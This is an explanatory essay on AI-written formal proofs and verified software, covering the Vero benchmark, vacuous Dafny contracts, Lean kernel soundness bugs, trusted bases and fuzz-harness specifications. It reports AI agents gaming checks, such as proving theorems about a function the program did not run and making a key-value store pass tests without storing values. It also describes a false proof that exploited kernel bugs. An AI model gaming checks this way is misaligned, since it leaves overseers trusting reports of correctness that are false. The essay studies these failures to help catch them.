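*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on properties that the agents couldn't choose or change. Its benchmark contains 43 software projects translated into Lean from real repositories in Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq. Together, the projects have 743 operations and 2,705 human-reviewed properties. For example, one property of a small bank ledger is that a new account starts with a balance of zero.

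In one mode, the agent writes the code for every operation and proves every property about it. In the other, it receives working code and writes only the proofs. The agent has 90 minutes to solve a project, and it must prove every property to do so, because any unproved property might be false.

| Model | Projects solved, code and proof | Projects solved, proof only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 | 25 |
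| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual properties about its own code but completed only 27 of the 43 projects (63%). No agent completed any of the ten hardest projects in either mode.

One of those ten is "piggybank", a program that holds money on a blockchain. All four agents proved the same 17 of its 23 properties in both modes. Each of these concerns a single call, for example that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. No agent proved the other six in either mode. Those concern every state the program can reach, for example that its recorded balance matches the money it holds, and to prove them an agent must find an invariant for itself.

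In some cases, the agents proved more properties when they wrote the code themselves. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that still met every property. The agents proved all 250 properties in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were less efficient. No property restricted running time, so a team that needs fast code has to add such a requirement or measure speed separately.

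The weaker agents scored low partly because of the time limit. When Claude Opus 4.8 also had to write the code, it left 1,095 properties unproved, including 1,074 it hadn't attempted.

Newer models can do more, at least with expert help. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that Claude wrote a new Lean kernel, con-leche, and proved that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, with 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel. But the Lean developer Joachim Breitner supervised the work closely, so the result isn't comparable with Vero, where the agents worked alone.

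### Verified programs with almost no contract

Vero fixes the properties in advance. If an agent can choose them, "verified" may mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three "surfaces" on which verified code can fail:

- **Acceptance.** Does the verifier accept the program?
- **Binding.** Does the program's postcondition refer to the separately written specification?
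- **Fidelity.** Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

Suppose a separate file defines TransferCorrect as the six clauses C1 to C6. An AI could write a transfer method with no postcondition. Dafny might well accept this method whatever it did with the money, but the method would fail the binding check. If TransferCorrect contained only C1 and C2, a method with TransferCorrect as its postcondition would pass the binding check and could still move everyone's money to A.

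To see how often this happens, Vempaty and colleagues reran a method that Yue Chen Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula published in 2025. In that method, a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty's team used Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

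| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Bound to the separate specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of this. It contained an example method without a postcondition, followed by a few expected results, and the model imitated it. Dafny assumes such expected results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. It still proves that these programs finish, among other things, but not that they return the right answer. Most of them did, but the evidence for that comes from the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed, and not from the proofs.

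Vempaty and colleagues caution that an unbound contract can still be meaningful. A postcondition such as "r == 2 * x" fixes the result but fails the binding check because it doesn't mention anything in the separate specification. A specification that is always true passes. The 1.9% therefore isn't the share of programs with a meaningful contract, and 5.3% is a better upper limit on that share, because without a postcondition nothing in the contract constrains the program's result.

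The researchers also tested their own system, VCG, which rejects unbound contracts automatically. VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs for one set of Rust exercises, and 124 of them (11.48%) failed hidden tests. For a second set, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. These failures could have come from a specification that didn't match the task, or from a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. The researchers didn't determine how many failures each caused.

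Passing the tests didn't mean the contract was right either. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed, only 535 (40.7%) had contracts that also passed when the researchers tested them.

### Checks before accepting a proof

A team that receives code and a proof from an AI can go through these checks in order:

| Check | What it catches |
| --- | --- |
| Fix the theorem statements before the agent starts | Theorems that the agent has weakened, deleted or redefined |
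| Read the statements and all the definitions they use | Valid theorems that don't mean what people think |
| List the axioms behind each theorem | Assumptions and gaps hidden in other files |
| Reject unfinished proofs and unapproved assumptions | Claims that nobody has proved |
| Recheck everything with an independent checker | Bugs in the first checker and attempts to bypass it |

**Fixing the statements.** In Vero, agents may write only in marked places. The grader copies the text from those places into a fresh project, so changes anywhere else are lost. For Lean projects in general, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator, which does a similar job. It checks that the agent's theorems exactly match those in a separate trusted file, called the challenge, including every definition they depend on. For the bank, the challenge file would define the ledger and state C1 to C6, and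 the agent would supply the proofs and the code for transfer.

An agent that can't change the statements can't fix a mistake in them. If the challenge contained the original contract, which contradicts itself on self-transfers, an honest agent would have no solution to submit. Vero therefore also accepts a formal proof that a specification can't be met. Such proofs exposed several errors in the benchmark that reviewers had missed.

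**Reading the statements.** The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A version that allows 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but a misstatement can also be true and much easier to prove than the intended theorem.

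The same mistake could weaken the bank's contract. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 4 is 0. If the ledger stores balances as natural numbers, C2 ("no balance falls below zero") is true of every program. A transfer that doesn't check the sender's balance could take 4 units from B's balance of 3 and leave B with 0. C1 and C6 would still expose the error, but a contract that relied on C2 alone would not.

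Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated the danger using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A deliberately misleading version also relied on subtraction stopping at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

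Accidental mismatches are common too. The Xena Project reports that OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

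Reading a statement can take a long time. The Xena Project describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra. The statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of certain exceptional groups. A software contract can have the same problem if C1 to C6 refer to a "balance" that the code calculates through many layers of other definitions.

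**Listing the axioms.** Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof uses another theorem that nobody has finished proving. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. According to Lean's manual, three standard axioms are acceptable, but `sorryAx` in the list indicates an incomplete proof.

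The list of axioms can change even when the theorem doesn't. Artificial Wasteland found that a one-line theorem used two of the standard axioms in one release of Lean and all three in the next, because the later release used a different proof of a background fact. A team should therefore check that every axiom on the list is permitted, rather than require the list to stay the same.

Vero's grader rejected 368 attempted proofs because they depended on unapproved axioms. Most of these came from agents using a legitimate Lean feature, not trying to deceive. The feature checks a claim by running compiled code, so the proof relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. On one project, the best agent's proofs of 28 of 53 properties were rejected for this reason, even though at least some of the properties were true.

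The grader also checks whether the proofs are about the program that runs. During the benchmark's development, an agent proved its theorems about one function while the compiled program used another. That second function was a correct algorithm, and its results matched the reference on 20,440 generated inputs, so testing didn't reveal the switch. But no proof covered it, and the proofs would still have succeeded if it had been wrong. Vero now rejects such submissions.

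To recheck a proof independently, Comparator builds the agent's solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm hostile code can do. It then exports the proof as plain data and checks it outside the sandbox, so code in the submission can't interfere with the check. It can use several kernels written by different people, all of which must accept the proof. This protects against a mistake in one kernel, but not one they all share.

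### When a kernel accepts a false proof

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean's kernel. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the proof exploited a bug in the kernel, which failed to check some of the information in definitions of a complicated kind of data type.

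Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "false" and reported it. A proof of "false" can be used to prove anything, including that a program that moves everyone's money to A obeys C1 to C6. The Lean team had a fix an hour after the report.

The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the copy that checked the proof was a week old and had a different bug that its developers had already fixed. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the Lean fix, warns that a proof exploiting the Lean bug could get past comparator too, and advises people to update both kernels.

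Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few simple rules and build complicated data types outside the kernel, where a mistake can't make the logic contradictory. Paulson also writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

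The bug supports the first point, because it was in the kernel's handling of data types. De Moura replies, correctly, that it was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic, but a kernel with more code has more room for such mistakes.

The second point looks weaker now. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can catch such errors, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because these mistakes came from a deliberate search.

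Another kernel adds more protection the more independently its developers wrote it. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had copied the design of that part.

Some people suggested preventing such attacks by restricting the code that can run inside Lean while it builds a proof. De Moura argues that this would not help, because an attacker could write the proof file directly. The kernel has to reject every bad proof, wherever it comes from.

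Lean's developers had known about the wider problem for some time. In May 2025, Rute (2025) asked in the Lean community's chat for an official checker that submissions had no known way to exploit. Comparator now fills that role, but AI has also made it easier to find bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three more kernel bugs that AI testing had found by September. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug outside the kernel that made Lean display a false proof as checked.

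Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them. One is con-leche, the kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent. That proof rules out mistakes in con-leche's code, but not in the compiler that turns the code into a running program. The Lean team therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, which uses a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so if the official kernel has a bug, it could in principle have accepted a faulty proof.

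These fixes make it much harder to get a false proof accepted, because the same proof would have to exploit flaws in several kernels. For an ordinary software team, a misleading theorem is probably the greater danger. Kumar's proof was a demonstration, and other people exposed it within days. But about one in eight of OpenAI's Lean files didn't state the main theorem of the corresponding paper, and checking them with more kernels would not have detected this.

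Very large proofs are still hard to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that compilation succeeded only on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of rechecking with external kernels doesn't scale to that size.

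## What the proof assumes about the world around the code

The proof that transfer obeys its contract assumes that calls happen one at a time, that every call runs to the end, and that numbers can grow as large as necessary. Each of these assumptions can fail in a real bank, even if the bank runs exactly the verified code.

Suppose A, B and C have their starting balances of 5, 3 and 0, and transfer(A, B, 5) and transfer(A, C, 5) arrive at the same moment. If the server runs them in parallel, both can read A's balance before either changes it. Both checks that A has enough money then pass, so A ends with 0, B with 8 and C with 5. The total has risen from 8 to 13.

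A crash can destroy money as well. Suppose the power fails during transfer(A, B, 2), after the program has taken 2 units from A but before it has given them to B. If the balances are on disk, the bank restarts with balances of 3, 3 and 0. The proof is still correct in both cases, but it covers only calls that run one after another and finish.

### The trusted base and the model gap

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it says and that the proof does not itself check. For the transfer program, it includes at least these parts:

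| Part of the trusted base | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The contract and its definitions | A clause is missing |
| Unverified code around the program | The web server swaps the sender and the receiver when it passes on a request |
| The model of the programming language | The model has unlimited numbers and the language doesn't |
| The compiler | It drops the test b[sender] ≥ n while optimising the code |
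| The operating system and the hardware | The disk reports that it has saved a balance when it hasn't |
| The proof checker | It accepts a false proof, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026 |

A model gap is a difference between the world the proof assumes and the world the program runs in. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what they wrote down.

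The main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent was asked to make one faster. Its version handled six times as many requests and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could regenerate them whenever a test requested one.

Krentsel and colleagues see both gaps in this case. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, which is a requirement gap. The benchmark's values were predictable and real clients' values are not, which is a model gap. Fixing one gap would not fix the other. Even without the written requirement, though, using random values in the benchmark would probably have exposed this trick, because the program could not have worked out what to return.

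A sound proof covers every run that its model allows, but no others. For example, a proof that a program survives crashes may assume that a storage device actually writes data when the program requests it, but some devices don't. Models also go out of date. A program for a graphics processor can work until a driver update reduces the memory available to the program.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. Certifying this for the model gap would require a description of everything relevant in the world, including conditions that don't exist yet. The argument is convincing about certainty, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for any particular program. A function that sorts a list depends on far less of the world than a bank's server does, and a better model can remove many of the differences between the model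 and the world.

### Fixed-size numbers and timing

One common difference is in the size of numbers. A signed 32-bit integer can hold any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The smallest value has no positive counterpart, because 2,147,483,648 is one too large to fit.

Suppose a function returns the absolute value of x, and its postcondition is result ≥ 0. For ordinary whole numbers the proof is easy, because −x is positive whenever x is negative. But in Java, the absolute value of −2,147,483,648 is −2,147,483,648, because the result wraps around to the negative end of the range. The C standard doesn't define what happens in this case.

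A verifier can prevent this mistake if its model uses numbers of the same size as the program's. Each addition then brings an extra proof obligation. For transfer, it is

b(receiver) + n ≤ 2,147,483,647

The existing invariants are enough to prove this. The program adds money only if the two accounts differ and the sender holds at least n, so b(receiver) + n is at most b(receiver) + b(sender). That is at most the total of all balances, which is 8. A bank that holds more than 2,147,483,647 units in total would need a larger integer type or a further restriction.

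Time is often missing from the model. Suppose a function compares a four-digit PIN with the correct one and stops at the first wrong digit. It gives the right answer for every PIN, so it satisfies any contract about its answers. But it takes slightly longer when the first digit is right. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 10 guesses for each digit, or 40 in total, instead of up to 10,000.

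This limitation applies even to seL4, a microkernel that is among the most thoroughly verified software. Its developers have proved that its specification implies strong security properties, but they have to deal with timing channels empirically.

### Models written beside the code

A model can also describe the wrong program. This happens easily when a person or an AI reads code and writes a separate version in a proof language. Suppose the real transfer program lacks the test b[sender] ≥ n, but the AI includes it in the Lean version because transfers normally have one. The proofs about the Lean version would succeed, but customers could still overdraw their accounts.

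Separate models are still useful for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including race conditions (errors that depend on the order of simultaneous events). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news. But they point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so this kind of work doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

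Having a tool translate the code into the proof language is safer. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes using two tools, Charon and Aeneas, to translate part of Binder, a Linux driver that programs use to communicate with each other, from Rust into Lean. The team then proved that whatever bytes a user program sends, the code that decodes them returns either a valid object or an error code and never stops abruptly.

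Even this result depends on some handwritten material. The proof uses one unproved axiom about the function that gives the size of a data type. The team also had to remodel some code because the tools don't yet support unions, which let different types of data share the same memory. The translation tools are also part of the trusted base, but unlike a model written for one program, they can be tested on many.

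### Proofs about compiled programs

A proof about the compiled program removes more of these assumptions. The processor executes this program directly, so the proof doesn't require trust in the compiler or a model of the source language. seL4's proof originally connected the kernel's C code to its specification. The developers later extended it to the compiled binary, which removed the need to trust the compiler and the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program.

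In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied this approach to existing software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, which means running it on very many generated inputs in search of a failure. Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has at least one fuzz harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and uses it to call the library. Anthropic and Theorem used these harnesses as specifications, so nobody had to write new ones. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

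1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for a RISC-V processor. It adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory wrongly or does something that the C language leaves undefined.
2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's formal descriptions of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
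4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. For each one, the program ends normally, with no memory errors and no failed assertions. This holds for every response the modelled operating system can give and every way it can arrange the program's memory. The limit is adjustable, but raising it requires a new proof.

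The AI could cheat in the fourth step, because a program that exits immediately never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logged and audited every patch.

The theorems cover 239 entry points, the functions through which a harness receives its input (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A compiled program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so people hardly need to read them. Writing them takes a lot of computation, though, and reducing the amount of text the model must generate is one of the steps still needed to make such proofs routine.

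Claude found hundreds of bugs during this work. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which attackers can often exploit.

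Some harnesses also check that the library gives sensible results. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it and crash if the result differs from the original. A proof that this harness never crashes therefore also proves that no data is lost. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

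Three things remain in the trusted base. The harness and the exact theorem must express what people mean by correct behaviour. The models of RISC-V and Linux must match the real ones. Rocq must be sound, along with the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on.

The models cover only programs with one thread, which do one thing at a time, so a theorem of this kind couldn't rule out the two parallel transfers that created 5 units of money. The programs must also be statically linked, with all their code in a single file. OpenNET lists hardware faults among the risks outside the proofs.

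Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so they run a differently compiled version of each library, which the theorem doesn't cover. They still benefit from the patches, because a bug fixed in the source code is fixed in every version. Work has also begun on the more common x86 processors, whose instruction set is considerably harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the complete behaviour of a 64-bit x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first to be published.

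### A proof about one way to use a library

Lim and colleagues object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications. A typical harness calls a few of a library's functions once, in a fixed order. Other programs may use the library differently, and the theorem does not cover them.

They illustrate this with a small library for reading a stream of bytes. A program opens a stream, reads it in pieces and closes it. Simplified, the function for reading is:

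```
read(h, buffer, len):
  if h.pos ≥ h.cap: return 0
  if len > h.cap: len := h.cap
  copy len bytes, starting at position h.pos, into buffer
  h.pos := h.pos + len
  return len
```

Here h.cap is the length of the stream, and h.pos is the program's current position in it. The third line is wrong because it limits each read to the length of the whole stream instead of the length that remains, h.cap − h.pos.

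The harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. When it reads, h.pos is 0, so the whole stream remains and the limit happens to be right. This harness never crashes, and an AI could prove that for every input up to 64 MB.

Suppose another program reads a 64-byte stream in two chunks of 40 bytes. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39. For the second, h.pos is 40 and only 24 bytes remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the function doesn't shorten the request. It copies bytes 40 to 79, reading 16 bytes past the end of the stream.

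Reading in chunks is the normal way to use such a function, so the bug would matter. But Lim and colleagues invented this library, and they don't report that any of the project's 239 theorems hid such a bug.

They found that the harnesses leave out a lot. For 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public, they counted how many of each library's functions appear in its harness. The average was 22.1%, with 6.5% for cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, and 58% for zlib. These figures may overstate coverage, because a function counts as covered if it appears once. The harness in the example covers all three functions but still misses the bug.

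### Covering every caller

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with a "verification harness" that can make any legal sequence of calls. The harness treats its input as a list of instructions. For the stream library, each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and a number to use with it. A proof that this harness does not crash on any input would cover every sequence of calls it can produce.

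Random sequences would also include misuse, such as reading a stream after closing it. A resulting crash would be the caller's fault, as it is when a caller breaks a precondition. The harness therefore tracks whether a stream is open and skips illegal operations. It also restricts the values it passes, so that a read never requests more bytes than the buffer can hold. It does not restrict the contents of the stream, because the library is responsible for handling bad data.

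An AI agent works out the rules from the library's code and documentation. It writes rules about the order of calls in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The rule for reading is

(¬read W open) ∧ G(close ⇒ X(¬read W open))

Here ¬ means "no", G means "always" and X means "from the next step". ¬read W open means that no read happens until an open happens, if one ever does. The whole rule forbids reads before the first open and between a close and the next open. The agent found 234 such rules across the 29 libraries. The new harnesses use 89.3% of the functions on average. Lim and colleagues reviewed the harnesses by hand. They left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, because their harnesses would have been too long to review properly.

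A verification harness can miss some legal callers. Lim and colleagues describe a proof about a harness as a proof about every well-behaved client, but their printed example for the stream library doesn't cover every such client. It calculates the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so it never reads exactly 64 bytes, although the rules allow that. It stores the length of a stream in one byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It also keeps only one stream open at a time, although the paper counts programs with several open streams as legal. The example does produce the two 40-byte reads that would expose the bug, but a library could still pass the proof and fail for a legal caller.

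Proofs about these harnesses are harder than the existing ones. With a fixed sequence of calls, each call starts from a known state, and a prover can follow the program from beginning to end. A verification harness makes any number of calls, and each one starts from whatever state the earlier ones left behind. The prover needs an invariant that holds in all those states. For the stream library, it is

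h.pos ≤ h.cap

A correct read preserves the invariant because it copies at most h.cap − h.pos bytes, so the new position is at most h.pos + (h.cap − h.pos) = h.cap. The faulty version breaks the invariant, because two reads of 40 bytes move the position to 80 in a 64-byte stream. The prover also has to show that whenever the harness records an open stream, the library has a valid one.

In a real library, the invariant has to describe complicated data in memory, including which part of the program may use each piece. The prover has to express this at the level of processor instructions, which lack the source code's names and types. Agents already struggle with invariants in easier settings, such as the "piggybank" program in the Vero benchmark. Lim and colleagues haven't proved their harnesses, and have published them as a challenge. They found new bugs in the libraries when they used the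 harnesses for ordinary fuzzing.

The original theorems still establish something that fuzzing can't. If a program uses a library exactly as the harness does, no input below 64 MB will crash it, provided the models are accurate. For many libraries, that includes the most exposed situation, in which a program passes a stranger's file to the library. The theorems also cover widely used software and led to hundreds of fixes. But "verified" describes 239 particular ways of using the libraries, and gives no guarantee for a program that uses a library differently.

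### Faults around verified systems

Unverified code around a verified core is another common source of failures. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for them in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 faults:

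| Where the fault was | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

None of the faults were in the verified protocols. In Chapar, for example, the verified part relied on the network to deliver each message at most once, but the code around it used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates. Because of one of the faults in the tools, a prover crash could count as a successful verification.

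One of the specification faults was in IronFleet. Its developers wanted the system to carry out each request exactly once, but the specification didn't require this. The transfer contract has the same omission. Suppose a client sends transfer(A, B, 2), the reply gets lost, and the client tries again. The balances go from 5, 3, 0 to 3, 5, 0 and then to 1, 7, 0. Both calls obey all six clauses, but A has paid twice. The contract can't forbid this because it doesn't distinguish a repeated request from a new one.

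The study's sixteen faults in three research systems are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. But a perfect specification would have prevented only three of them, which suggests looking for faults mainly outside the specification.

Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the bug in Lean's kernel, found the same pattern in 2026 when he fuzzed lean-zip, a compression library written and verified in Lean. Neither of the two faults he found was in the verified compression code. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an extremely large array, the calculation of its size overflowed, and the runtime reserved too little memory. The other was in lean-zip's code for reading archives, which nobody had verified. That code relied on the size stated in a file's header, so a tiny file could make the program request an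 enormous amount of memory.

People can also overestimate how much of a system the proofs cover. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" (software components) of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the project had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

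### Testing what the proof trusts

Once a proof covers the core of a program, testers can concentrate on the trusted base instead of searching for a transfer that breaks C1 under the model. They still need to run transfers in parallel, cut the power halfway through a transfer, send the same request twice and try the largest numbers the program can store.

Tests against outside sources can catch errors in the contract. Suppose an AI turns an encryption standard into a contract and copies one constant wrongly. A program with the same wrong constant satisfies the contract and can even decrypt its own messages. A known-answer test compares the program's output with a published example, and an interoperability test exchanges messages with an independent program. Either test would reveal the mistake, because neither relies on the contract.

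Anthropic and Theorem ran a large test of this kind. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. To see whether that description matches real Python, they ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. Despite its proof, the interpreter behaved differently from CPython on the rest, up to about 850 programs, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

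*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) combines proof and testing in software where mistakes are especially dangerous. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel first checks that each program is safe, but its checker rejects some safe programs because it analyses each number separately. Suppose a program writes u bytes to an 800-byte buffer, then writes up to 800 − u more bytes directly after them. The second write always ends by byte 800. The checker tracks only that the write's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600.

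A system called BCF lets the user's computer supply a proof that a program is safe to load into the kernel, the most powerful part of the operating system. The kernel then needs a proof checker, and an attacker who can fool the checker can load unsafe code. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C that nobody had verified, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. In some steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. The researchers showed that an attacker could use such bugs to forge a proof.

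Keel is a verified replacement. Its developers wrote the checking procedure in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the unsafe case is impossible. They then wrote a C version of about 6,600 lines and proved that it never misuses memory, always finishes in time proportional to the size of its input, and accepts a proof only if the Lean version does.

Their model assumes as little as possible about the rest of the kernel. When Keel requests memory, the model allows the request to succeed or fail, so the researchers had to prove that Keel behaves safely either way. A model of the bank could likewise allow a power failure to stop the program after any step. The proof of C1 would then fail, because the program could stop after A has lost 2 units but before B has received them.

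The researchers still had to trust several things:

- the part of the kernel that states what the user has to prove
- their definitions of computer arithmetic and of the subset of C they use
- their descriptions of the kernel functions that Keel calls
- the 268-line program that prints the verified code as C
- the C compiler

They reduced one of these risks by also proving that their subset of C agrees with the semantics used by CompCert, a verified C compiler. Testing helps with the rest. Cai and colleagues ran Keel on real eBPF programs, 1,891 separate proofs, and 64 million proofs generated by differential fuzzing, which gives two programs the same input and compares their outputs. On the 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted everything that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker had rejected. It also rejected the forged proofs that BCF's checker had wrongly accepted.

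A mistake in the printing program or the compiler could easily have shown up in these tests as a wrong answer. But comparing two checkers can't reveal a mistake in something they both rely on. BCF's checker and Keel get the statement to be proved from the same part of the kernel. If that part leaves out an unsafe case, both checkers will correctly accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. To find such a mistake, testers would have to run the accepted eBPF programs and check whether any access memory they shouldn't.

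## Finding behaviour the contract fails to forbid

If the transfer contract lacked C6, the bank could refuse every request without violating it. Testing the bank's real program would not reveal this gap, because that program accepts the transfers it should and obeys the other five clauses. Fuzzing can help find the missing clause, but only when a tool also tries out wrong behaviour.

### False clauses and missing clauses

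| What the tool tries out | Warning sign | What it may have found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The real program, on many inputs | The contract rejects a result | A false clause, or a bug in the program |
| A wrong program or a wrong output | The contract accepts it | A missing or weak clause |

The original transfer contract had a false clause, C3, which a sensible program violates on self-transfers. A fuzzer that checks each of the program's results against the contract will report the violation as soon as it tries a self-transfer. The fuzzer can't reveal a missing clause this way, because it checks only the clauses the contract contains.

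*Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue, 2026) describes Spec-Agent, a system that tests contracts by fuzzing real programs. A language model writes a contract for an existing C++ function, and the system turns the contract into a check that runs with the code. A coding agent turns the function's unit tests into a fuzz harness. If the fuzzer finds an input that violates the contract, the system passes that input to the model, which tries again.

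With its best model, Spec-Agent produced contracts that no test run violated for 85.87% of 651 functions from BDE, a collection of C++ libraries, and 77.73% of 508 functions from BlazingMQ, a message queue. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code with the same harnesses, reached 81.48% on BDE and 66.69% on BlazingMQ.

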